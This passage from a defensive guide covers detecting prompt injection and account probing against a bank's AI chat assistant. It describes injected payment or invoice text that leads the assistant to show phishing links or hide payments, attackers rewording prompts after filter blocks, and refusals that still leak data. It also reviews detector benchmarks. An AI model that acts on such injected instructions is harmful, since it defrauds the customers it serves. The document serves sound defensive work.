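The bank had at first classified the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. An analyst can easily make this mistake after seeing only the first test, in which the tester typed everything. Recording who wrote the text in each reply would help to correct it, since code that is harmless to others when the customer types it is dangerous when it comes from an invoice.

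### Recording who wrote the text

To use authorship as a signal, a bank has to record it separately for each payment or document. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by a language model, has a good way of doing this. It labels every value with the place where it entered the system, such as an operator, a camera or the robot's memory. A rule for each field sets which sources may change it. For instance, only an authenticated operator or supervisor can normally set the robot's destination. Text on a sign keeps the label "camera", however sensible it looks, and the label goes into the audit record.

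The alternative, one trust score for the whole context, would be almost useless in a bank. The context for "Show me my recent transactions" might contain the bank's instructions, the customer's question and 30 payments with text from 25 authors. Nearly every customer has received a payment from someone else, so nearly every context would get a low score.

For a transfer, the author is the payer, and the record can hold an identifier for the payer's account. For a card payment, the author is the merchant. An uploaded invoice is harder to attribute because the customer supplied the file but someone else wrote it. The safest label is "uploaded document, author unknown", with the customer recorded as the uploader.

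Labels can also get lost when the assistant copies text. In the invoice test, words from the document became the name of a beneficiary. If the bank stores that name with the customer as its author, a stranger's text will be attributed to her when it is used again next month. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that keeps a text's origin when an agent stores the text and restores it when the agent reads the text back. In a test of 400 scenarios, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real flows. A bank can start much more simply by copying the invoice's label to the beneficiary's record.

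Common logging formats do not make this easy. In OpenTelemetry's example of a retrieval, each document has an identifier and a relevance score but no author. Microsoft's Copilot record also omits the author, although it identifies the file behind a suspected injection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, found that systems often log sources or tool calls, but the methods for using those logs are fragmented.

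Third-party text is too common to justify an alert by itself, but knowing it was present helps an analyst investigate a strange reply. The analyst should read that text first. If the context contained only text from the bank and the customer, the likely causes are direct injection or a fault.

### Replies with unfamiliar links or requests for login details

An attack the filter missed can still show up in the reply. Blue41 lists some typical changes: the assistant adds outside web addresses, leaves out information it would normally show, or uses data sources and tools in unusual ways. Missing information is easy to overlook. If a customer asked for all their payments and the assistant fetched 30 but listed only 29, an injected instruction may have caused it to hide the attacker's payment.

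Web addresses are the easiest of these changes to check. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists separate alerts for phishing addresses in an agent's reply, in a tool's output and in a user's message, and another for addresses of unclear origin in AI applications. Separate alerts help a bank because a customer who pastes a phishing address into the chat may only want to know whether a text message is genuine.

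Microsoft's alert for replies covers addresses already known to be malicious. Microsoft also describes checks on a domain's age, reputation and similarity to a brand, which can help with new addresses. But a bank's assistant needs to link to very few sites, so the bank can be stricter and treat every domain outside a short approved list as unfamiliar.

A precise rule could combine the author with the contents of the reply. It raises an alert when one exchange meets all three of these conditions:

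1. At least one fetched item has an author other than the bank or the customer.
2. The reply contains a web address whose domain is not on the bank's approved list.
3. The reply asks the customer to log in or to give a password, PIN, card number or one-time code.

Suppose a florist refunds a customer with the reference "Refund 5512, see flowers.example". When the customer asks for her recent transactions, the assistant lists the refund with its reference. The florist wrote the reference, and the address is not on the approved list, but the rule raises no alert because the reply contains no request for login details. With only the first two conditions, the rule would raise an alert for every customer with such a refund who asked the same question.

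| Reply | Text from a third party | Unfamiliar address | Request for login details | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the florist's refund and its reference | Yes | Yes | No | No alert, correctly |
| Explains how to reset a PIN, with a link to the bank's login page | No | No | Yes | No alert, correctly |
| Lists a refund with the reference "Credit note ready, log in at power.example" | Yes | Yes | Yes | False alarm |
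| Uses text from a payment to send the customer to a false login page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert, correctly |
| Contains code from an invoice but asks for nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Missed attack |

The assistant caused the false alarm by repeating an electricity company's words. The bank could avoid it by removing exact copies of payment descriptions from the reply before testing the third condition. But the rule would then miss a phishing request that the assistant quoted word for word, so I would not make that change if analysts can handle the extra alerts.

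The missed attack resembles the second bank's case, in which the code ran without asking the customer for anything. Detecting it requires a separate rule, which could flag any reply containing web page code beyond the app's own formatting. The third condition also has a weakness because it relies on a program to recognize requests for login details in ordinary language, and the bank must measure how often the program makes mistakes.

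### Blocked messages followed by one that succeeds

A filter's log can show an attacker's repeated attempts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) is a published rule for detecting this pattern, written for the filters in Amazon's service for running AI models. It raises an alert when the same combination of user, model and account has more than one violation. The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the last hour. Misunderstandings by honest users and overly strict filters can cause false alarms.

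Positive Security describes only one blocked attempt before the first success, so this rule might have raised no alert. It also doesn't check what happens after the blocks. A bank could instead look for a blocked message followed within ten minutes, in the same session, by an accepted message that leads to the same kind of request. At the second bank, both messages asked for a new beneficiary. The new rule would not flag a customer who hits an overly strict filter and then asks about opening hours, but it would flag one who rewords an honest request.

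Microsoft has one alert for injection attempts that its filter blocked and another for attempts that it detected but let through because of the settings or low confidence. Both alerts have medium severity. A bank should probably respond faster to the second, since the text reached the model.

The blocked messages and the harmful reply may also belong to different customers. Positive Security's testers practiced in their own account, and a criminal would have good reason to do the same before sending payments to anyone else. The victim's session would then contain no blocked messages. An analyst who finds a suspicious payment can connect the two customers by checking whether the payer has had messages blocked in the assistant. This check fails if the criminal practices in one account and pays from another.

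### From one reply to the payment behind it

Suppose the rule raises an alert about a reply that sends a customer to a false login page. Her record lists 30 fetched payments. The analyst looks them up in the ledger and searches their descriptions for the unfamiliar domain. If one description contains the domain, the analyst finds it within a few minutes.

Finding the injected text takes longer if it is spread over several payments or the model has reworded it. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method for finding the text in the context that caused a model's reply. *PromptLocate* (2025) tests a similar search on an instruction that an attacker has divided among three product reviews, with the aim of finding the users who wrote them. Both methods need the text of the context. A bank that logs only identifiers can rebuild much of that text from the ledger and the recorded version of the control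 program.

Other methods start from a suspicious tool call. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mixed 600 logs of successful attacks with records of 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. Its program compares each tool call with what the user asked for, then traces unexpected calls back to the text that prompted them. It found the exact log line where the malicious text entered in 94.17% of the attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it succeeded in 94, while the best of the other methods succeeded in 76.

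NeuroTaint found the right line in only 40 of those 100, though it did well in its own test. The two tests measured different things, and Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the competing programs from their descriptions, so the comparison is not decisive. Still, it suggests that a bank should test such a program on its own logs before relying on it.

AgentTracer would be little help with the bunq case in any event, because it excludes attacks that cause no tool call. The only call in that case fetched the customer's transactions, as she wanted, and the harm was in the reply.

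### From one payment to every affected customer

The analyst now has one payment and needs to know who else is at risk. Suppose the payer sent the same text to 5,000 customers in payments of €0.01 each, for a total of €50. The first row of the table follows from that assumption, and the other numbers are invented to show how the search narrows.

| Question | Records to search | Customers |
|---|---|---|
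| Who received the text? | Ledger, by payer and description | 5,000 |
| Whose assistant read it? | Fetched data, by payment identifier and hash | 600 |
| Whose reply contained the false address? | Replies, by domain | 450 |
| Whose account then had a login from a new device? | Logins, by customer and time | 12 |

For the second step, the bank needs to log a keyed hash of each payment description. The single hash in the grocery record covered all 23 payments, so the bank cannot use it to find one description in other customers' lists.

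An analyst can use the identifiers of the 5,000 payments to find every exchange in which an assistant fetched one of them, even if the payer changed a word in each description. Searching for the hash finds exact copies from other payers, such as a second account that sent the same text to 800 more people. If the attacker changed both the text and the account, the analyst can still search the replies for the false domain.

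The bank needs to call the 12 customers with new logins at once, and it should block those sessions while it checks them. It also needs to warn the other 438 who saw the address. For the remaining 150 whose assistant read the text, the analyst has to check whether the model ignored the instruction or followed it in some other way, such as by leaving a payment out of the list.

The other 4,400 customers have seen nothing yet, but the payment is still in their history, and their next question about transactions could bring it into the assistant's context. The bank should block the payment's description from reaching the model, then search the fetched data again to check whether any assistant has read it since.

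## Telling attacks from ordinary messages: detectors and false alarms

The rule for unfamiliar links and login requests is a simple detector. A bank can run several other kinds of detector on the same log, and all of them miss some attacks and flag some harmless events. A detector's *detection rate* is the share of attacks it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless events it flags. Almost everything customers type is harmless, so even a 1% false alarm rate can produce far more alerts than a bank's analysts can read.

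| Detector | What it needs from the log | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | The text, or one field such as a link's domain | Attacks in words that nobody put on the list |
| Planted marker | The reply, or only the result of a search for the marker | Leaks in other words, and attacks that leak nothing |
| Classifier that scores text | The text during the check, then the score and version | Attacks unlike its training examples, and requests that are harmful only because of who makes them |
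| Comparison with normal tool calls | The order, inputs and outputs of tool calls | Attacks that change only the reply, and thieves who use the assistant normally |

### Fixed patterns and planted markers

A fixed pattern is a rule that matches particular words, characters or addresses. It takes little computing power, and an analyst can see exactly why it raised an alert. It works best on fields with a narrow range of legitimate content, such as a beneficiary's name, which should never contain web page code.

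Free text is harder to classify, whether in customers' messages or payment descriptions. A customer may write "ignore my last message, I meant November" simply to correct herself. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector can do well in tests on attacks and plain harmless text but still block realistic harmless messages that contain such words.

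In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested a filter that looked for words about transferring, sending, paying and deleting, using 30 malicious scenarios with 12 versions of the attack in each. The filter reduced the share of successful attacks only from 33.3% to 20.0%. It let all 20 harmless scenarios through, but 20 scenarios are too few to predict how it would handle messages from a bank's customers, who often write about transfers and payments.

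A planted marker is a random string that the bank puts where no legitimate reply would repeat it, for example in its instructions to the model. If the string appears in a reply, the model has disclosed at least part of those instructions. False alarms are very unlikely because the string would not appear by chance. If the bank uses a new string for each version of the instructions, the analyst can also tell which version leaked.

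OWASP lists a related warning sign, access to a decoy that no legitimate task requires. A bank could create a fictitious account, and any tool call that requests it points to an attack or a fault in the bank's own software. Neither a marker nor a decoy would have helped at bunq, because the phishing reply disclosed no instructions and the only tool call was an ordinary one.

### AgentDojo's banking tasks

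Many tests of detectors use the same simulated bank account, which comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for AI agents in four settings. The banking setting has 11 tools, 16 customer requests and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 pairs of a request and a goal. One customer request is to pay a bill, and one attacker goal is to have as much money as possible sent to another account. A British government version of *AgentDojo* gives the example "What's my total spending in March 2022?", which is very close to the grocery question.

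The attack text is in the data that the tools return. After each run, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated account to check separately whether the agent completed the customer's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. This avoids relying on a language model as judge, which might itself follow the injected text.

In 2024, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents, and a detector reduced this to 8%. Newer models resist the same attacks much better. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 20 banking pairs on each of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and no attack succeeded on either. On the full banking suite, Yin measured an attack success rate of 4.3% against DeepSeek's chat model with no defense.

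A failed attack can still harm the customer. In Kodathala's attacked runs, Fable 5 completed none of the customers' tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 60%, though both completed all of them without an attack. A stranger's payment description could therefore stop a customer from getting an answer even if it cannot move her money. An ordinary question that goes unanswered after the model has read third-party text is another useful signal for the bank.

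Kodathala also tested a rule that allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven tool calls in which the models tried to do what the attacker wanted, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. With the rule in place, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

*CT0* (2026) found a similar trade-off for a guard that used fixed patterns. The test combined 32 AgentDojo tasks with two attack texts. The guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 0 in 64 attacked runs, but the number of customer tasks completed in those runs fell from 42 to 18, a loss that the attack figures alone would not show.

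An attack's success also depends on where its text appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by putting identical text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. Across AgentDojo's four settings, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions, compared with 8.8% and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the banking setting, moving the text reversed the order of attack success rates in 43 of the 78 pairs of models.

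A bank that chooses a model because the model ignores instructions in payments may still be exposed to a supplier's altered tool description. The log needs to record the versions of both the tool descriptions and the bank's instructions.

### Classifiers that score text

A classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the bank flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more attacks but causes more false alarms. If the bank also logs the scores of texts it doesn't flag, analysts can later count how many alerts a different threshold would have raised, even if the bank hasn't kept the texts.

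*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 classifiers on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls with no attack present, so every output was certain to be harmless. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then inserted attacks into the data and repeated the calls.

The table shows six of the classifiers. The false alarm rates use each classifier's default threshold. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted each classifier's threshold until it flagged 1% of the harmless outputs.

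| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

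One of PIGuard's false alarms came from a banking task in which the customer wanted to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned only a short confirmation that the password had been updated, and PIGuard gave that confirmation a score of 1.00. If the bank's software drops flagged outputs, the task fails.

An AgentDojo task needs three or four tool calls on average, so a detector has several chances per task to raise a false alarm. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured the effect on a working agent that used DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without a defense, fewer than 10% of the standard attacks succeeded. PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

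A supplier's figures can mislead a bank if the detector was trained on examples from the test. PIGuard detected 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions, but its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent tests without having trained on either, apparently because its training examples had the same form as tool outputs. A bank should therefore prefer a classifier trained on structured records and test it on the bank's own transactions.

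The bank can also change the text it gives the classifier. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false alarm rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection. At the stricter threshold, though, PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of attacks. A bank could also check only the fields that outsiders write, such as payment descriptions.

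Another approach is to give a general language model the customer's request and the tool output, then ask whether the output contains an unwanted instruction. Liu's two models found 54% to 78% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Their results may depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), four wordings gave detection rates from 11% to 93%, and the wording with the highest rate also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one test set. The bank should record the wording as part of the filter's version, because a small edit can suddenly change the number of alerts.

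Some attacks look like ordinary requests. A content-safety classifier that Kodathala tested flagged only four of eight attacks that asked for unauthorized actions. It would do no better with a thief who uses a stolen phone to request a change of address.

A classifier that does well in a large test can also fail in a particular system. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) added a scanner from LlamaFirewall, a set of tools that includes Prompt Guard, to an agent that handled three AgentDojo banking tasks. Four of six attacked runs ended in an unauthorized transfer, both with and without the scanner. Six runs are too few to judge the scanner in general, but a bank can repeat the trial on its own assistant in an afternoon.

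All these tests used attacks written in advance, and detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### Comparing tool calls with normal behavior

A bank can also look for unusual actions and ignore the wording of messages. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns from traces of normal sessions, which are ordered lists of an agent's tool calls with their inputs and outputs. The program gets these traces from a gateway that passes calls between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the bank's instructions or the model's reasoning.

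TraceAegis works in four steps:

1. It assigns the tools to levels according to the order in which the agent normally calls them. Tools that the agent calls in either order share a level.
2. It uses the levels to split each trace into short sequences of calls.
3. A language model summarizes when each sequence normally occurs. In a medical example, pain in a knee or an arm leads to an orthopedics referral.
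4. For a new trace, the program checks whether it has seen these sequences before, then whether the usual conditions apply. If either check fails, it raises an alert.

A bank's assistant might normally read an invoice, look up the beneficiary, show the customer a summary and then pay. If it paid before showing the summary, it would fail the check on the order of actions. If it saved a beneficiary and paid it after a question about groceries, the order might be normal, but the conditions would be wrong because the question didn't call for a payment.

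The test covered two simulated agents, one that directed patients to hospital departments and one that handled company purchases. Each had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. With the two best language models, TraceAegis detected 93% to 97% of the abnormal traces. The same models detected 49% to 78% when they judged the traces without the learned rules. Removing the levels lowered one model's detection rate for the hospital agent from 97.0% to 57.7%.

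The program also detected 132 of 140 altered sequences that a technology company's own testers created in a working system. That system looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages, always in the same order. Bank customers change the subject, abandon payments and ask several things at once, so their normal behavior will be harder to learn.

TraceAegis also keeps the relations it has learned, so if an attack gets into the training traces, the program will continue to treat its sequence as normal. When the bank adds a tool, harmless sessions may raise alerts until the program has learned from new traces.

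Like AgentTracer, this kind of detector would probably have missed the bunq attack. It should be used with a detector for replies, and detecting account probing requires counting failed lookups.

### Refusals that still leak

*I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a refusal in the log means the defense worked. Leal, a researcher at the outsourcing company TELUS Digital, set up 24 AI models as bank customer-service assistants and ran automated injection attacks on them. Every model was vulnerable to at least some attacks, with success rates from 1% to over 64%. The article doesn't match these rates to named models, so a bank can't use it to choose a model.

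Some models wrote that they could not help and then disclosed the information anyway. A program that recognizes refusals by their opening sentence would log such a reply as a refusal. An analyst who counted refusals would conclude that nothing had leaked, and a high refusal rate could make the assistant look safer than it was.

This is a good reason to keep the refusal and the output filter's result in separate fields, as the grocery record does. The filter has to check the whole reply even after a refusal. Reply length also helps, since a genuine refusal is rarely 2,000 characters long. An analyst can sort refusals by length and read the longest first, if the bank has kept the text.

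Leal recommends regularly reviewing refusals for leaks. In the tests, the most damaging replies seemed harmless at first glance. One disclosed the weights of payment history and other factors in a credit score, and an output filter that checked only for card numbers would have passed it.

### One million messages a day

Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90% flags 90 of the attacks. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks:

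precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts) = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

An analyst would have to read about 112 alerts to find one attack. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a detector that found all 100 attacks would have a precision of only 1.0%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, cutting false alerts to about 1,000 a day and raising precision to about 8%.

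The bank can improve precision further by requiring a second signal before it raises an alert. Suppose the second signal detects 80% of attacks, has a false alarm rate of 1%, and makes mistakes independently of the first. It confirms 72 of the 90 true alerts and about 10 of the 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 88%. The bank no longer gets alerts for the other 18 attacks, so it should keep those events in the log for later searches.

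| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Work at five minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours a day |
| One signal, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 91 hours a day |
| Two independent signals | 72 | 10 | 88% | 7 hours a day |
| Two signals that share 38% of false alarms | 72 | 380 | 16% | 38 hours a day |

Published tests often contain a much higher share of attacks than a bank would see. The results for TraceAegis imply that each test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces, and that the two best models had false alarm rates of about 3% to 8%. In those tests, 93% to 97% of their alerts were correct. At the bank in this example, even a 3% false alarm rate would mean 30,000 false alerts a day, and only about 0.3% of all alerts would be correct.

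Small tests can't confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% either. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a classifier with a true rate of 0.9% would also raise none about one time in 20. Its rate on τ-bench was 0.7%, or about 7,000 false alerts per million harmless outputs.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not a useful measure here because a program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate at this bank but detect no attacks.

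The bank can measure the false alarm rate by running a new detector for a day without acting on its alerts. With so few attacks among a million messages, nearly every alert will be false. Staff can measure the detection rate by sending known attacks through test accounts.

### Why signals are seldom independent

The last row of the table uses the overlap measured in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which compared two configurations of one detection system. Of the first configuration's 92 false alarms, 35 (38%) were also false alarms in the second. If a bank's two signals overlapped as much, 380 false alerts would remain instead of 10. Two configurations of one system probably overlap more than unrelated signals would, so the 380 figure is only illustrative.

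Two signals overlap when one harmless cause triggers both. The electricity company's credit note, which caused a false alarm under the rule for replies, might also trigger a classifier that reads payment descriptions. The two checks run at different steps but respond to the same words. Similarly, a customer who buys a phone on holiday has both a new device and a foreign network address, and she may well mistype her password on the unfamiliar keyboard.

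One detector can also change the text the next one receives. *DefenseComposer* (2026) examined harmless tasks that failed when four defenses ran in sequence. In some of these failures, one defense had rewritten or removed information that a later one needed. A bank should log the text's hash before and after each filter, so an analyst can see which version each filter checked.

Overlap is useful if the second signal flags mostly the same attacks as the first, because requiring both would then leave up to 80 true alerts instead of 72. The bank therefore needs to measure overlap separately for attacks and harmless messages.

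Combining signals from different sources is better than checking the same text twice. For instance, the ledger could show that one payer had sent the same payment description to thousands of customers within an hour. That signal is largely independent of whether the description sounds like an instruction. Payroll companies also send identical payments, so the bank would have to exclude them.

### Responding in proportion

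Even at 88% precision, about one alert in eight concerns an innocent customer. OWASP suggests basing the response on the certainty of the alert and the possible harm, and says logging alone may be enough when either is low.

| Response | When it helps | What it costs a wrongly flagged customer |
|---|---|---|
| Record the alert | The signal is weak, or the request could do little harm | Nothing she notices, though staff may later read her conversation |
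| Ask for stronger authentication | Someone else may be using her phone or session | Usually less than a minute, but she is locked out if she can't receive the code |
| Remove tools | Injected text may cause a payment or a change to the account | She must use the ordinary app or call, and may miss a payment deadline |
| Hand the conversation to staff | The case is unclear and a mistake would be expensive | She waits, repeats her request and may have to prove her identity again |

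The response has to suit the threat. Stronger authentication can stop a thief with a stolen phone, but not an attacker who puts instructions in a payment description, because the real customer will pass the check. It could even help the attacker if the customer has just read a false request to log in and is expecting a login prompt. The bank could instead remove the description from the assistant's context and still show the customer the date and amount.

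Removing tools disrupts customers less if the bank removes only those that can make changes. The customer can still see her balance and ask about fees. But the bank has to act before the tool call. In the task with the false alarm about a password, PIGuard flagged the confirmation after the password had changed. If the software stopped there, the customer would have a new password and an unpaid bill, so the assistant must tell her which part it completed.

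A bank can also delay an action instead of refusing it. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that holds uncertain actions while the agent continues, then decides when it has more evidence. On AgentDojo, the monitor reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, slightly more than without the monitor. With a stricter version that refused every uncertain action, the agent completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. A bank could similarly hold a customer's first payment to a plumber until the customer confirms the plumber's name in the app.

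Handing alerts to staff is the most burdensome option for both the bank and its customers. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 false alerts from the detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would take 167 hours of staff time a day, and customers with real problems would wait in the same queue. Requiring two independent signals would reduce the false alerts to 10, which would take staff less than two hours a day.

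## Account probing: from telephone banking to chat

An account prober types the same sentences as a customer who wants help, so a bank has to count how many accounts one person asks about and how many of those lookups fail, where a lookup is any check of an account or personal detail against the bank's records. Companies that protect telephone banking have kept such counts for more than a decade, and much of their method also works on a chat log.

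### What different answers reveal

Suppose someone who isn't logged in asks the assistant for help with a locked account and gives an account number and a birth date. If the number is wrong, the assistant replies that there is no such account. If only the birth date is wrong, it replies that the birth date doesn't match. The second reply confirms that the account exists, so a prober can keep the number and try other dates.

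Revealing which detail is wrong also makes guessing much easier. Suppose a bank asks for a birth date and the last four digits of a Social Security number. Customers aged 18 to 98 have about 29,000 possible birth dates, and there are 10,000 possible four-digit combinations. If the bank says only that the details don't match, someone who knows neither might need 290 million guesses. If it says which detail is wrong, 39,000 are enough. Few probers start with no information, though. Someone with a stolen list may need only one reply per person to learn which details are correct.

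Other differences are easier to overlook. "We've sent a code to the number ending 07" confirms that an account exists and reveals two digits of a phone number. If a messaging service shows the account holder's name to anyone who enters that person's national ID number, it reveals both the name and that the person banks there. A slower reply for real accounts can also confirm that an account exists.

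The usual remedy is to give the same answer to every failed check. A language model that receives information about which detail failed may mention it despite its instructions, so it is safer for the identity service to send the model only "passed" or "failed" and record the reason in the log. This is slightly inconvenient for honest customers, who have to recheck everything they typed.

Customers can also probe other people's accounts. At a bank that shows the recipient's name before a transfer, a customer could ask to pay one account number after another, cancel each time, and collect the names. This leaves a run of recipient lookups in the log with no payments after them.

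None of these requests is odd in itself, since banks want the assistant to help with locked accounts and new recipients.

### Probers, password guessers and customers who mistype

Failed checks have several causes, and the bank should respond to each differently. Unlike a password guesser, who is trying to get into the account, a prober wants information and may never log in.

| | Customer who mistypes | Password guesser | Account prober |
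|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts tried | Usually one | One, or many with a few common passwords | Often many |
| What changes between tries | A character or two | The password | The account number, card number or personal detail |
| After a success | Continues with the original request | Uses the account | Often moves to the next account or leaves |

Some useful measurements come from outside banking. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, studied eight years of remote logins to computers at a US research laboratory. Users who eventually got in rarely needed more than ten tries. Javed and Paxson treated a failed username as a typing error if it differed by only one character from a name that had worked before from the same machine.

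A bank can apply the same idea to birth dates without logging the dates themselves. When a check fails, the identity service compares the typed date with the right one and logs only a short description, such as "one digit different" or "day and month swapped". Three such entries on one account suggest that the customer is mistyping, while three dates with nothing in common suggest guessing. The description must never reach the model, which could reveal to a prober how close the last guess was.

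### The Pindrop study of automated phone lines

Before chat, people probed accounts through the automated menus of telephone banking. In *Lifecycle of a Phone Fraudster*, presented at the Black Hat security conference, Balasubramaniyan, Bandyopadhyay and Calhoun (2014) described a way to detect these callers. All three worked for Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centers, so the study also promotes their employer's business. The data covered 100 million calls from 18 million phone numbers about 12 million accounts.

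The method for finding probers didn't need to listen to the calls. It used call records, which contain the caller's number and the times when the call started and ended. Some also contain the account number and each menu step. From these records the program computed three groups of features, meaning measurements that may separate fraud from ordinary calls:

- **Reputation** covers what is already known about the phone number, such as its carrier, whether it is a landline, mobile or internet number, and any complaints about it.
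- **Velocity** covers the number's activity over time, including how often it calls and how many accounts it asks about.
- **Behavior** covers the order of menu steps within a call. The program cut each sequence into short pieces and kept the pieces that best separated fraud from ordinary calls.

The count of accounts is the simplest of these and probably the most useful for a bank's assistant. For each phone number, a database query counted the distinct accounts that callers had asked about, so a customer who calls 30 times about her own account has a count of one.

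The main example came from an organization that pays state benefits, not from a bank. It involved nine calls from one phone number in ten minutes. The white paper, also called *Lifecycle of a Phone Fraudster*, reproduces a sample of the menu steps, in which the caller tried several PINs and then asked for a replacement card. In another example, from the slides, a caller phoned seven times in an hour, entering invalid account numbers until one worked and then entering a PIN.

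The best-known result is that reconnaissance was visible well before many takeovers. According to the white paper, the program could detect it ten days ahead for 46% of takeover calls. The slides give the same 46% but a lead time of up to two months, and list the figure under the benefits provider. Both documents also give ten days as the longest lead time in a separate case, fraud with stolen calling cards, so the figures may have been mixed up. Either period would give a bank time to act.

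The 46% is the share of takeovers that had suspicious calls before them, so a bank can't use it to work out how many suspicious calls led to a takeover. The study gives a false alarm rate of under 2% for its analysis of call audio, but none for probing. If 1% of the 12 million accounts had looked equally suspicious for innocent reasons, staff would have had 120,000 accounts to check.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

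Recent published evidence of probing still comes mostly from phone lines, and from companies that sell protection against it. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) describes continuing reconnaissance in automated phone menus. It gives a rate of one fraud attempt in every 599 calls in 2024, compared with one in 2,901 in the 2014 slides. Both rates include every kind of fraud, not only probing, and they are only loosely comparable because Pindrop's customers have changed.

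Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports more than 15,000 fraudulent calls by bots to one US healthcare provider. The bots used the provider's phone menus to check Social Security numbers, birth dates and balances without speaking to staff. They also learned which menu choices triggered a security check. Pindrop's researchers heard no signs of a synthetic voice, but concluded that the callers were bots because their commands resembled a script. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells identity checks, describes bots that test account numbers and balance ranges in the same way.

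A chat assistant is at least as convenient for a script as a phone menu, because the script can send text directly and read the reply exactly, so probers will probably use it too. But a bank can't use the phone figures to estimate how much probing its assistant receives, and will have to measure that itself.

### From phone records to chat fields

Most of the phone features have a counterpart in a chat log.

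| Phone feature | Chat log field | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier, type of phone, complaints | Network provider, age of the device's record, earlier alerts | A new device on a hosting company's network |
| Accounts per phone number | Keyed hash of each account number, with device, address and session | One device that asks about eight accounts in an hour |
| Frequency and length of calls | Time of each message | A lookup every three seconds for an hour |
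| Runs of similar numbers | A flag for account numbers close to the previous one | Account numbers in sequence |
| Order of menu steps | Type of request, result of each identity check | Two failed checks, a passed check, then a card request |

The flag for similar numbers comes from the calling-card case, in which robots tried one number after another. The program has to compare the numbers before it hashes them, because similar numbers don't have similar hashes. It also has to hash numbers that match no account. If the log leaves the account field empty whenever a lookup finds nothing, an analyst can't tell 50 tries at one wrong number from single tries at 50 different ones.

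Counting by session works poorly because a prober can close one chat and open another. The nine calls in ten minutes became suspicious only when somebody looked at them together. A bank should therefore also count by device and network address.

A phone menu records exactly which key the caller pressed. In chat, a program has to infer the type of request from free text and will sometimes mislabel it, so the behavior features will be less reliable than on the phone. The counts don't depend on these labels as long as a separate service performs each lookup.

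### A score that rises with each failure

An attacker can easily avoid a fixed limit, such as ten failed lookups an hour, by going more slowly. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) solves a similar problem on computer networks, where attackers try many addresses to find a vulnerable server. The program it describes keeps a score for each source and updates it after each attempt, regardless of the time between attempts.

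For a bank, assume that honest lookups fail 5% of the time and a prober's fail 80% of the time. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is from a prober than from an honest customer:

failure: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = +2.77

success: ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56

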